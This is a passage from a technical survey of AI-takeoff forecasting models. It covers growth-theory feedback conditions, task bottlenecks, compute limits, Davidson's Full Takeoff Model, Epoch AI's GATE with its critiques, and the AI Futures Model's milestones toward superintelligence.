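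The observed productivity gain is about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not shown that AI clearly helped engineers. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean 2% to 4% a point. At 9%, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by just under half, which is less than the doubling required.

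Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback is currently too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, but the margin is smaller than the uncertainty in their inputs. They obtain r with the same shortcut that gave a threefold overestimate for Stockfish. They also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. Assuming tenfold growth instead of threefold raises r to 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7% a point, below the observed 9%. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research inputs are growing faster than the calculation assumes, r is lower and the threshold is higher.

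The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing. In a METR note (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The result is good evidence that feedback was incomplete during 2025 and early 2026, but much weaker evidence about 2027.

### Tasks that cannot replace one another

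Both calculations treat research effort as a single quantity, but real research consists of many tasks, and plentiful output from one may not make up for a shortage of another. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) builds on William Baumol's 1967 observation that sectors with rapidly rising productivity, such as agriculture, often shrink as a share of the economy while slower sectors grow. Growth may then depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

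Economists measure the problem with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is how easily one input can replace another. Suppose AI does half of all research tasks, people do the other half, and AI's output then rises a millionfold. Total research output rises a thousandfold if σ is 1, but less than doubles if σ is 0.5. With σ at 0.5, moving all the people to the tasks AI doesn't do raises the limit to four times the original output, or a hundred times if 90% of tasks are automated.

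In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply this idea to US economic history. They find that machines have improved at individual tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than workers have. Automation therefore raises growth mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving workers to rapidly improving machines. A summary by Markus' Academy, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes around half of past growth to automation. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls the remaining human tasks "weak links" and argues that growth accelerates only after automation has removed the vast majority of them.

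Jones and Tonetti's simulated futures vary widely. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites a result in which output is only 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In the fastest scenario, which applies the pace of Moore's Law everywhere, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to the blog Bayesian Investor (2026). The blog's author expects at least 30% because of earlier automation. Jones and Tonetti warn that their paper is preliminary and its numbers may change. Weak links slow growth in all of these runs, but the size of the delay depends on how fast automation reaches the remaining tasks.

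Opponents of the weak-links view base their reply on that speed. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, calculate that growth becomes explosive once AI performs 13% of tasks in every sector, including research. Their model sets σ at 1, which rules out bottlenecks by assumption. They acknowledge that real bottlenecks are important, but answer that automating new tasks fast enough can offset the drag. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, add that in GATE, a simulation of AI and the world economy, bottlenecks slowed growth less than they had expected.

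How fast is sufficiently fast? *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of a 1% improvement in AI technology. It raises the amount of AI research labour that each chip supplies by η%, and it shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do by μ%. Suppose that σ is below 1 and AI labour is already plentiful. The human-only tasks then limit research, and total effort is proportional to

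(human-only share)^(−1/(1−σ))

A 1% improvement therefore raises the limit by μ/(1−σ)%, and sustained acceleration requires

r·μ/(1−σ) > 1

It also requires r·η > 1, or AI labour itself becomes the bottleneck. With r = 1.2 and σ = 0.5, each doubling of the technology level must cut the human-only share by about a quarter. Cutting that share requires AI that can do new kinds of work, not just more or cheaper copies of the same AI.

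Software has weak links too. If two stages of training use equal amounts of computing and AI improves only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double. A component that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can double only once more. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce temporary "growth spurts". *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick only the low-hanging fruit, so early successes may be a poor guide to how well agents will do on harder problems.

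Even a lasting acceleration could be narrow. AI could improve rapidly at algorithm design, mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked quickly, while its other abilities advance slowly. A narrow acceleration would not produce superintelligence unless it spread to other abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think it could spread, for instance if a narrow system discovered algorithms that learn new skills from far less data.

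### Scarce compute for experiments

AI researchers test most ideas by training models, which requires computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If software improvements allow a fixed stock of chips to run more automated researchers, each one has less computing power for testing ideas.

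Whether this stops an acceleration again depends on σ, this time between research compute and researchers' work. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ with two models. In their baseline model, compute and research work substitute easily for each other, so AI research could accelerate without more chips. Their alternative assumes that useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. In that model σ is close to zero, so extra researchers add almost nothing without extra compute. The data on research compute and wages were too limited to decide between the models, and Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

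Eth and Davidson accept that experiments are expensive and that training a system from scratch takes months, but argue that developers may be able to work around both problems, so neither necessarily prevents a runaway loop. This shows that the problems could be overcome, but how much the workarounds would save is still an empirical question.

Training compute may impose a separate limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that improvements in the first stage of language-model training have been worth about 2.5 times a year at the largest scales but only 1.5 times at small scales. Some new algorithms, in other words, help mainly when developers also train larger models. They illustrate the extreme case with

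capability = min(S, T)·T

where T is training compute. With T fixed, better software raises capability only until S reaches T, and after that it has no effect. But the pattern may also reflect what developers were looking for. They were expanding their hardware, so they had reason to search for algorithms that worked well at large scale. Developers with a fixed stock of chips might search for different ones and find them.

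An experiment could help settle the dispute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories randomly assign different amounts of staff and compute to research teams, though they note the expense. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### Full automation and infinite growth

The software loop assumes fixed hardware, but in the wider economy AI could also help produce more chips and machines. Korinek and Suh model this case in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They rank all human tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computing power a machine needs to do each one. An automation index marks the most complex task machines can do and rises exponentially at a preset rate.

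The result depends on whether human tasks have a maximum complexity. If they don't, some work always remains for people, and this work can hold back growth when σ is below 1. If they do, which Korinek and Suh justify by the brain's finite capacity, machines can do every task by a definite date. Growth changes before that date, because beyond a certain level of automation capital and labour become interchangeable at the margin, even though some tasks still need people.

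Full automation of ordinary production is not enough to make growth infinite. Machines then build more machines, and output grows exponentially. The singularity appears when Korinek and Suh add an innovation sector and automate enough of that too. A simplified version, with every task automated, shows the mechanism. Let A be the level of technology, K the stock of machines, Y output and s the share of output that people reinvest:

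Y = A·K

dK/dt = s·Y

dA/dt = k·K^λ·A^(1−β)

The stock of machines grows at rate s·A. More machines do more research, which raises A, and a higher A makes the stock grow faster. With any positive λ and β, output becomes infinite in finite time. Even an r of 0.25, the estimate for US productivity, is enough for this, whereas the software loop on fixed chips needs r above 1.

This result assumes that the economy can produce more of every input it needs. If a fixed input, such as land or minerals, has an exponent of θ in the production equation, output is proportional to A·K^(1−θ), and an explosion requires r > θ. At r = 0.25, an explosion happens if θ is 0.2 but not if θ is 0.3. The constraint is tighter if other inputs cannot readily replace the fixed one. Korinek and Suh find that adding fixed factors to their own model can hold back growth and eventually lead to stagnation.

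### Conditions and dates

Korinek and Suh assume that full automation takes 20 years in one scenario and five in another, because the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave that range in 2023. They then calculate how output and wages change along the way. In their simulations, growth in the AGI scenarios is about ten times faster than in a business-as-usual scenario, where machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks in each period.

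Models that satisfy the condition for explosive growth can still give very different dates for a singularity, depending on how far feedback exceeds the threshold and how fast the economy is growing at the start. Davidson and colleagues note that output may take many decades to become infinite if feedback is only slightly above the threshold. In one of their illustrative calculations, which ignores bottlenecks, full automation of software research and a little automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years.

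Whether self-improvement is self-amplifying can also change during the forecast. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, an AI system can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and the increasing difficulty of research can later end it. A group of laboratories that share improvements can be self-amplifying even if none of them would be on its own. A constant r taken from one firm or one period could miss these effects.

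Forecasting a date for superintelligence also requires a link between software efficiency and ability. If the ECI kept rising by 4.5 points for each doubling of efficiency, twenty doublings would add 90 points. In the earlier example, those doublings would take 7, 20 or 101 years, depending on r. To get an arrival date, a forecaster still has to decide when AI takes over the research and what score counts as superintelligence.

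## Compute-based economic models: the Full Takeoff Model and GATE

Growth theory gives the condition for self-amplifying AI research, but not when AI takes over the research. Compute-based economic models produce a date by assuming that AI can do a given share of human tasks once developers have trained it with enough effective compute. Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built the Full Takeoff Model on this assumption in 2023. In 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, used the same assumption in its Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE), a model of the world economy where investment depends on returns expected decades ahead.

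### Davidson's two thresholds

Davidson started from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, usually called Bio Anchors. Cotra used the human brain and evolution as reference points to estimate the computation needed to train transformative AI, and assumed steady exponential progress in hardware and algorithms. Davidson instead made this progress depend on research spending, using the kind of growth equation described in the previous section. He also let AI take over research and other work gradually, starting well before it could do everything.

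The Full Takeoff Model tracks the share of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, that AI could readily do. "Readily" means that automating a task would be profitable and take less than a year of engineering and reorganisation. Davidson defines AGI as AI that could readily do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, which is a higher bar than matching a typical human.

Davidson's central estimate is that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10³⁶ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in a computation). AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times less effective compute, or 10³² FLOP, and he interpolates between the two thresholds. He expects the effective compute used in training runs to grow more than fivefold a year between them, and possibly a hundredfold. Crossing the gap would take 5.7 years at fivefold growth and two years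 at hundredfold growth.

Growth is this fast because AI progress increases investment as well as speeding up research. Davidson values AI at the 20% threshold at about $10 trillion a year, since wages make up about half of a $100 trillion world economy. Firms were spending only about $100 billion a year on chip research and $20 billion on AI software research, so they could afford to spend far more. The extra money pays for larger training runs, better chips and better algorithms. These raise effective compute and automate more tasks, including research tasks, which speeds up research further.

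Davidson expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them in about three years. To estimate the uncertainty, he ran a Monte Carlo simulation and adjusted the results by judgement, because the model leaves out some sudden jumps in progress and some obstacles to using AI. Assuming continuous progress, he gave about a 15% chance that the transition would take less than a year and about 60% that it would take less than five. He warned that new arguments could easily change these numbers.

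The dates describe what AI could do, and actual use could lag far behind. Davidson expected that, if developers made AI safe to deploy, firms would take about ten years to go from using it for 20% of tasks to more than 95%. Some readers doubted that people would hand over research to systems they did not trust. Davidson accepted that checking AI's work could be the last human task, but replied that he would still count AI as able to automate everything if only a lack of trust held it back.

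### The parameters behind the 2023 forecast

Davidson thinks the gap between the two thresholds is probably the biggest influence on the speed of the transition. The compute required for full automation also matters because it limits how wide the gap can be. He found it hard to get a transition longer than ten years without raising that requirement to at least 10³⁸ FLOP, a hundred times his central estimate.

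If the requirement for full automation stays fixed, a narrower gap also delays its arrival. Narrowing the gap enough to shorten the transition by two years delays full automation by three, because AI reaches the 20% threshold five years later and so has less time to help with the research.

Changing the requirement itself can move the date much further. Davidson thought developers would probably still be unable to train AGI in 2035 if it required 10³⁶ FLOP. Daniel Kokotajlo, who went on to lead the AI Futures Project, ran the model in 2023 with a requirement of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, over three million times lower. In his run, AI automated 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and a singularity occurred in mid-2028. Both men used the same equations, and most of their disagreement about dates came from the requirement, which nobody could measure.

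### GATE: from spending to effective compute

GATE starts in 2025 and covers every economically useful task, both physical and cognitive. The first of its three linked blocks turns spending into effective compute, the second turns compute into automated tasks, and the third turns human and AI work into output, part of which pays for more compute. The table gives the main defaults from Epoch AI's documentation and the ranges Epoch considers plausible.

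| Parameter | Default | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute to automate all tasks | 10^36.5 FLOP | 10³³ to 10⁴¹ |
| Gap fraction (how early automation begins) | 55% | 40% to 80% |
| Maximum gain in software efficiency | 10,000 times | 100 to 10¹² times |
| Steepness of chip expansion costs, χ | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Time needed to expand chip supply, a | 2 years | 1 to 4 years |
| Substitution between tasks, ρ | −0.65 | −5 to −0.2 |
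| Yearly discount on future consumption | 5% | 3% to 7% |

Epoch AI says that, in its experience, the first two parameters and the returns to hardware and software research matter most. The documentation gives no figures for their effects, and Epoch AI planned a separate sensitivity analysis. Still, some of the effects can be calculated directly from the equations.

With Q for the usable capacity of all AI chips and S for software efficiency, effective compute is

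C = Q·S

Better software improves every chip already installed, while better hardware improves only new purchases. Software efficiency grows according to

(1/S)·dS/dt = θ·S^(−φ)·I^λ · log(S_max/S) / log(S_max/S₀)

where I is yearly research spending, S₀ is the starting efficiency and S_max is the maximum. The constant θ makes growth match its starting rate of 70% a year. The first part is the research equation from growth theory, with money in place of researchers and φ in place of β. The fraction at the end starts at 1 and falls to 0 as software approaches its maximum. Hardware follows the same equation, with a starting growth rate of 27.5% a year and room for a 100,000-fold improvement.

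The returns to research are λ/φ. Epoch AI sets them at 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software. The hardware figure comes from Davidson, who divided the growth rate of chip performance per dollar by that of cumulative research spending. A similar shortcut gave a threefold overestimate for the chess engine Stockfish.

The software figure has a different problem. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), lists defaults of λ = 0.14 and φ = 0.32, which give returns of 0.44 instead of 1.25. This is because *GATE* scales λ down from 0.4, to allow for research spending that raises researchers' pay as well as their number, but calculates φ from the unscaled value. With constant spending and no maximum, software efficiency rises about 490-fold before its growth rate halves if returns are 1.25, but only about ninefold if they are 0.44. A user should therefore check which pair of exponents a simulation uses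 before interpreting its dates.

Spending on chips also buys less when firms expand quickly, because factories and specialised equipment take years to build. If x is the new capacity installed in a year as a share of existing capacity, GATE multiplies the normal cost by

((1 + a·x)^χ − 1) / (χ·a·x)

With the default settings, installing half the existing capacity in a year costs 3.75 times the normal price, and installing as much as already exists costs ten times the normal price. The tenfold multiple falls to 4.3 if χ is 3 and rises to 24 if χ is 5. It falls to 3.75 if the adjustment time is one year instead of two, and rises to 39 if it is four years. Chips wear out at 30% a year, so part of each year's purchases only replaces old ones.

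### GATE: from compute to automated tasks

GATE begins with 10% of tasks automated. Nothing more happens until effective compute passes a starting threshold, C₁. From there the automated share, f, rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute until all tasks are automated at C₂:

f = 0.1 + 0.9·log(C/C₁) / log(C₂/C₁)

Epoch AI took the default for C₂, 10^36.5 FLOP, from Cotra's report. Davidson's central estimate also builds on that report, so the similarity between the two models' thresholds is not independent evidence for either.

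The gap fraction sets C₁. It is the number of factors of ten between C₁ and C₂, divided by the number between the largest training run at the start of 2025 and C₂. That run used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 10.8 factors of ten below C₂. At a gap fraction of 55%, C₁ is 5.9 factors of ten below C₂, and each tenfold increase between them automates another 15% of tasks.

AI can do harder tasks by working on them for longer, so GATE lets a hundredfold increase in running compute replace a tenfold increase in training compute. With the default limit of 100,000 times more running compute, this makes the training requirement about 316 times smaller. All tasks then become automatable when the largest training run reaches about 10³⁴ FLOP of effective compute, 200 million times the starting level.

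The next table shows how the thresholds affect the dates if effective training compute grows tenfold every year. It holds growth fixed to isolate the effect of the thresholds, so the figures are not results from GATE, where growth varies with investment.

| Compute for full automation | Gap fraction | Years until the share starts to rise | Years until full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ FLOP | 55% | 0.8 | 4.8 |
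| 10^36.5 FLOP | 55% | 2.4 | 8.3 |
| 10⁴¹ FLOP | 55% | 4.4 | 12.8 |
| 10^36.5 FLOP | 40% | 4.0 | 8.3 |
| 10^36.5 FLOP | 80% | 0 | 8.3 |

Raising the requirement delays full automation and lengthens the transition, from 4.0 years in the first row to 8.4 in the third. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, every figure doubles, and the dates for full automation are 16 years apart. The gap fraction does not change the final date here because growth is fixed. In GATE, earlier automation raises output and leaves more money for AI, so a wider gap should make full automation arrive sooner, as in Davidson's model.

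The maximum gain from software also affects the results. Under the defaults, effective training compute has to grow 200-million-fold. If software supplies its full 10,000-fold gain, better chips and higher spending have to supply the other 20,000-fold. If the software maximum is 100-fold, they have to supply 2-million-fold. Epoch AI describes its evidence on this maximum as very uncertain, and the range in the table of defaults reflects that.

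Even when AI can automate a task, there may not be enough computing power to do it everywhere. GATE converts the compute used to run AI into digital workers, each of which does as much work as one person. A digital worker needs 10¹⁵ FLOP a year for the easiest task and 10²⁴ for the hardest, which is somewhat above an estimate for the human brain. The 10²⁸ FLOP a year available at the start of 2025 could run only 10,000 digital workers on the hardest task. Matching the human workforce of 3.6 billion would take 360,000 times as much compute.

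Hard tasks need even more running compute when the largest training run is smaller. If a task calls for ten times more training compute than the largest run has used, each digital worker needs a hundred times more running compute. The model therefore has to divide its computing power between running existing AI and further training, which makes more tasks possible and reduces the running compute that hard ones need.

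### Output and the bottleneck of human tasks

People and digital workers can replace one another within an automated task, but more work on one task only partly compensates for too little on another. GATE combines the work done on all tasks, Lᵢ, into a total labour input, L:

L = (∫ Lᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

A negative ρ makes the tasks complement each other. In the terms used earlier, the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ), or about 0.61 at the default. World output, Y, then depends on labour, ordinary capital K and a fixed factor F such as land:

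Y = A·L^(1−α−μ)·K^α·F^μ

By default, α is 0.35 and μ is zero, so land and natural resources do not restrict growth unless the user changes μ. A, the level of technology outside AI, stays constant.

Epoch AI gives a worked example of how much ρ matters. Suppose people start out evenly spread across tasks and AI then supplies unlimited labour for a third of the tasks. With ρ at −0.5, the total labour input rises to 2.25 times its original level if nobody changes jobs. The table extends the example to other values of ρ, to GATE's default assumption that people move freely to the remaining tasks, and to world output with ordinary capital held constant.

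| ρ | Labour input, nobody moves | Labour input, people move | World output, people move |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 7.6 times | 11.4 times | 4.9 times |
| −0.5 | 2.25 times | 3.4 times | 2.2 times |
| −0.65 (default) | 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 2.0 times |
| −5 | 1.1 times | 1.6 times | 1.4 times |

Unlimited AI labour in a third of all tasks thus raises output by 40% at one end of the plausible range and almost fivefold at the other. The effect of automation also rises steeply as AI takes over the last tasks. At the default ρ, with people free to move between tasks, unlimited AI labour can multiply the total labour input by at most 5.8 when AI does half of all tasks, 345 at 90% and about 120,000 at 99%. Most of the possible growth therefore depends on the last few tasks, for which the compute thresholds are least certain.

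### Investment by a planner who knows the future

A single imaginary decision-maker, whom economists call a social planner, controls all investment in GATE. Each year the planner divides world output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research. The planner also divides computing power between training and running AI. The goal is to maximise the lifetime welfare of a representative household:

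∫ e^(−(δ−n)t) · (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) dt

Here c is consumption per person, δ is the discount rate and n is population growth. The parameter η, 1.45 by default, sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as people become richer. A lower discount rate makes distant benefits count for more, which favours early investment in AI.

By default, the planner knows from the first day that AI will eventually automate every task and how much compute this will take. In the launch article, Epoch AI reports three main results:

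- Investment in computing may exceed 10% of world output, about fifty times its level in early 2025, and most of it comes before AI produces much value.
- The world can build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, even with modest returns to research.
- Economic growth rises to between 2 and 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year while automation proceeds, over roughly a decade.

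The growth result spans a very wide range. After ten years, the world economy would be 1.8 times its starting size at 6% annual growth and 110 times at 60%. The two-decade result depends on the assumption that enough compute can automate anything.

The investment result depends heavily on the planner's certainty. With the default settings, the planner immediately puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI. Epoch AI calls this unrealistic and advises readers to treat the results as qualitative. An optional setting lets investors doubt whether full automation is possible, which lowers investment and slows automation and growth. Even then, the simulated world always follows the most optimistic possibility they consider, so full automation still happens if they give it a 20% chance and otherwise expect AI to stall earlier.

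In its shorter guide to the model, Epoch AI describes the results as conditional on the assumptions, not as its own forecasts. It also warns of numerical errors, because the software searches for the best plan by repeated small adjustments and may stop at a poor one for some settings. Epoch AI suggests changing a parameter slightly to see whether a surprising result holds.

### Golub's review and other criticisms

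In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub praised GATE for its treatment of physical limits and of the difference between hardware and software progress. He disagreed outright only with the idea that an economy can accumulate digital workers as it accumulates machines. He argued that firms accumulate algorithms and chips, and switch AI workers on and off as needed. *GATE* describes the idea as a metaphor, chosen for simplicity and to stress that AI could replace every kind of human labour, and says that other formulations should give similar predictions. This disagreement therefore matters less for the results than his other criticisms.

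Golub's most serious concern is that the model keeps ρ constant. AI might at first do routine work that makes experienced professionals more valuable, and later supervise or replace them. He thinks many of the model's qualitative predictions could be fragile if ρ varies over time or between parts of the economy. The large differences between rows in the substitution table support this view. The technical paper lists the constant ρ among its limitations and leaves a richer version to future work.

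Golub also wanted to see how taxes, subsidies and competition would change investment. The planner in GATE considers everyone who benefits from research, while a company considers only its own share, so GATE includes an optional setting that reduces the planner's perceived returns to research by a factor of between 2 and 20. This range only covers underinvestment. Golub points out that companies racing for a dominant position may instead spend too much, and may ignore the risks AI creates for others. A forecast of actual behaviour could therefore be too high or too low, depending on which effect is stronger.

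Golub also asks about growth curves that look exponential but later turn out to be logistic. GATE already includes ceilings on hardware and software, so the question is how high they are. He questions the assumption that more training makes hard tasks cheaper to run, since the largest models usually cost the most per unit of text. A larger model can still be cheaper for a given problem if it needs fewer steps to solve it, but Golub asks for an explicit calculation.

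Reducing progress to effective compute hides other limits. *GATE* cites research suggesting that delays in moving data between chips could severely restrict training runs beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP of actual computation. Under the model's default settings, full automation needs a run of about 10³⁴ effective FLOP. Even if software is 10,000 times more efficient by then, the run would take 10³⁰ actual FLOP, which is well inside that range. The model also leaves out shortages of training data, and it lets AI do physical work without robots. If these constraints prove important, the model's dates are too early.

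Holding non-AI technology constant has the opposite effect, because AI could also speed up research in medicine, energy or manufacturing. *GATE* explains that including this feedback would often produce hyperbolic growth and unlimited future consumption, which are difficult to handle in the planner's calculation. This simplification is therefore part of the reason GATE produces no economic singularity, as it was in Korinek and Suh's model without automated innovation.

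### After full automation

Neither model has a capability scale that continues past human ability. In GATE, the share of tasks automated stops at 100%, and further training then has almost no value because no tasks are left to automate. The planner therefore cuts training compute to zero and uses the chips to run more digital workers. Epoch AI acknowledges that some valuable tasks may be beyond human ability and that GATE is likely to make poor predictions near and after full automation.

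The amount of work AI does continues to grow as digital workers become more numerous. Output rises, and the planner can put more money into hardware and software research until both reach their limits. GATE does not represent AI systems as researchers with better ideas. Under Genewein and colleagues' definition, which compares AI with a large organisation of experts, a vast and well-coordinated group of human-level workers might count as superintelligent. Bostrom's definition requires much greater ability, which GATE cannot represent. The date of full automation in GATE is therefore when AI can replace human labour, including physical labour, rather than when it becomes superintelligent.

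In the Full Takeoff Model, AI labour does speed up AI research, but the main forecast also ends when AI can perform 100% of cognitive tasks. Davidson separately estimates that, unless people choose to go slower, AI will very significantly surpass humans at nearly all cognitive tasks less than a year after AGI, because so many AI workers would be available for research. One objection is that human writing may be enough to train AI to about human level, but going much further could require new knowledge that AI has to produce itself, partly through physical experiments. Extra AI researchers could analyse these experiments faster, but would do less to speed up building the equipment and running them.

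## The AI Futures Model: from automated coding to superintelligence

Unlike GATE and the Full Takeoff Model, the AI Futures Model covers progress all the way to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project, a small research group funded by donations and grants, released it in December 2025. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland each supply their own parameters, so the model has no single official forecast.

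Like the two compute-based models, the AI Futures Model makes automation depend on effective compute, which research increases. The main difference is in estimating how much effective compute automation requires. Davidson and Epoch AI relied on comparisons with the human brain, while the AI Futures Project extrapolates from tests of AI systems. The AI Futures Project notes that the Full Takeoff Model originally gave 2040 for AGI, but gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer figures for compute and algorithms. GATE's median settings give 2034.

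### Five milestones

The model has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding. In the second, it acquires research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and learning from their results. In the third, human researchers are obsolete and AI improves itself. The same equations apply throughout, and the milestones mark where different parts of them become important.

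| Milestone | What the AI must be able to do | Resources it may use |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | Replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company | 5% of the company's compute |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Do an automated coder's work and match the company's top researcher in taste | A further 1% for research taste |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Lead the top researcher by twice that person's lead over the median researcher | Same as SAR |
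| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | A large technology company's resources and three months to prepare |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | Lead the best humans by twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | Same as TED-AI |

None of these milestones corresponds to human-level AI, because an automated coder could be far narrower and TED-AI has to match the best experts. As a practical test, TED-AI must be able to automate 95% of the jobs Americans do remotely, and a superintelligence must be able to do the same jobs at its higher level of ability.

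The equations describe AI research and do not calculate general ability. To estimate when TED-AI and superintelligence would arrive, the group converts research skill into general ability, a step it says it does "very roughly". An AI could excel at designing training experiments and still be mediocre at law or medicine, so the dates for these two milestones are less certain than those for coding and research.

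### Twice the human gap

Doubling a gap requires a unit, and the model uses standard deviations (SDs). For research skill, the group imagines drawing an unlimited number of people from the process that produced the company's researchers, for example by sampling parallel Earths. If an AI outperforms a fraction p of them, its score is the point on a standard normal curve with a fraction p below it. The AI becomes a superintelligent researcher when

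s_AI − s_top = 2·(s_top − s_median)

The model places the top researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 SDs above the median. The threshold is therefore about 9.3 SDs. If the normal curve held that far, roughly one person in 10²⁰ would reach this level, and 10²⁰ is more than ten billion times the number of people alive. The machine IQ of 180 in International Futures is only 5.3 SDs above average, and that average is for the general population rather than professional researchers.

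The threshold depends on how many researchers the top one is compared with. If the top researcher were the best of a hundred, at 2.3 SDs, an AI would qualify at 7 SDs; if they were the best of ten thousand, the AI would need about 11. To limit this problem for superintelligence, the group defines the median professional in a standard way, by imagining that everyone who took the SAT, the American university entrance exam, had trained for the profession.

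The scale also assumes that an SD has the same practical value at every level. In the model, moving from the median researcher to the top one multiplies the value of each chosen experiment by 3.7, and each further 3.1 SDs multiplies it by 3.7 again. A superintelligent researcher's experiments would then be about 50 times as valuable as a median researcher's, before any upper limit is applied. A survey of twelve people gave some support for equal steps within the human range, but there is no evidence about steps beyond it.

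### Automating coding

Stage 1 starts from METR's time horizons. The modeller chooses the horizon at which AI could replace a coding staff, then extends the trend until it reaches that horizon. The model relates the horizon to effective compute rather than calendar time, so a shortage of chips, money or staff delays the automated coder, and help from AI brings it forward.

Nobody knows how long the horizon needs to be. Kokotajlo asks whether one month at 80% success would be enough, or whether it would have to be 100 years. A hundred years is 1,200 times as long as one month, or about ten doublings. If each doubling takes five and a half months, the choice moves the date by almost five years.

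The shape of the curve is just as uncertain. The AI Futures Project argues that AI will eventually outperform people at coding tasks of any length. If so, the horizon must become infinite on some definite date, which cannot happen on an exponential curve. The group therefore prefers a curve on which each doubling of the horizon requires less effective compute than the last. But this shows only that the trend must stop being exponential at some point, and Kokotajlo accepts that the change could be sudden, so the argument gives little guidance about the next few years.

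In December, switching his version from this curve to an exponential delayed the forecast arrival of the automated coder by five years, to 2034. Using the faster recent trend, a doubling about every four months, brought the exponential version's date back to 2030. The parameter that controls the curve could move the date from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

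### Labour, compute and research taste

The model's research equation is close to the one from growth theory:

dS/dt = k·T·X·S^(1−β)

T is research taste, X is the rate at which the company can run experiments, and the other symbols have the same meanings as before. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, and more coding labour or compute lets the company run more of them.

In the model, both people and AI supply coding labour. The share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and the tasks complement one another, as they do in GATE. By default, a hundredfold increase in coding labour raises coding speed only tenfold.

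Experiments also need compute, which has diminishing returns too. By default, ten times as much compute counts as about 4.5 times as much. The elasticity of substitution between coding and compute is 0.87. Because this is below 1, even unlimited coders can speed up research only by a finite factor. The model's 90% range for this factor is 2 to 201, so compute could be either a severe bottleneck or a minor one.

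In the model, AI replaces each human researcher whose research taste it surpasses, and the company's research taste is the average taste of the remaining humans and the AI. Progress looks slow at first because AI replaces the weakest researchers. Progress accelerates once AI is better than nearly everyone and the whole company relies on its judgement.

The model also has an upper limit on intelligence, and growth in taste slows as AI approaches it. The AI Futures Project says this limit usually has little effect on the time needed to reach superintelligence. In International Futures, by contrast, the limit is so close to the superintelligence threshold that it largely determines when AI reaches that threshold.

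The equations have no separate term for training data, so they implicitly treat it as improving in proportion to algorithms. Lifland thinks modelling it separately would probably make the forecast dates slightly later.

### From coder to researcher

Stage 2 covers the time between an automated coder and a superhuman researcher. It is short if automated coding greatly speeds up research, if AI already has good research taste when coding becomes automatic, or if its taste improves quickly. Taste matters because a company with unlimited programmers but mediocre taste would write experimental code very fast, then wait for compute to run experiments of mediocre value.

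Kokotajlo checked this stage against his intuition. With his December settings, the model projected that in May 2030 AI would make coding about ten times faster and have the research taste of a median researcher at an AI company. He found that combination plausible, which is a check on whether the parameters fit together but not outside evidence that AI will reach either level in 2030.

Treating coding and research taste as separate skills is an assumption. Choosing an experiment may be a larger version of the decisions programmers make routinely. If so, progress at coding should carry over to research taste, and the gap between the two milestones could be small. METR's simpler model does not separate the two skills, so it does not forecast the period after a superhuman researcher arrives.

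### When only research taste improves

By Stage 3, extra coding labour adds little because experiments are waiting for compute. Fast growth then depends mainly on whether better research taste leads to still better taste quickly enough. To isolate this loop, the authors hold compute and coding fixed and ignore the upper limit. They measure progress by uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up AI research. The doubling ratio, b, is the length of one uplift doubling divided by the length of the one before, and it depends on three quantities:

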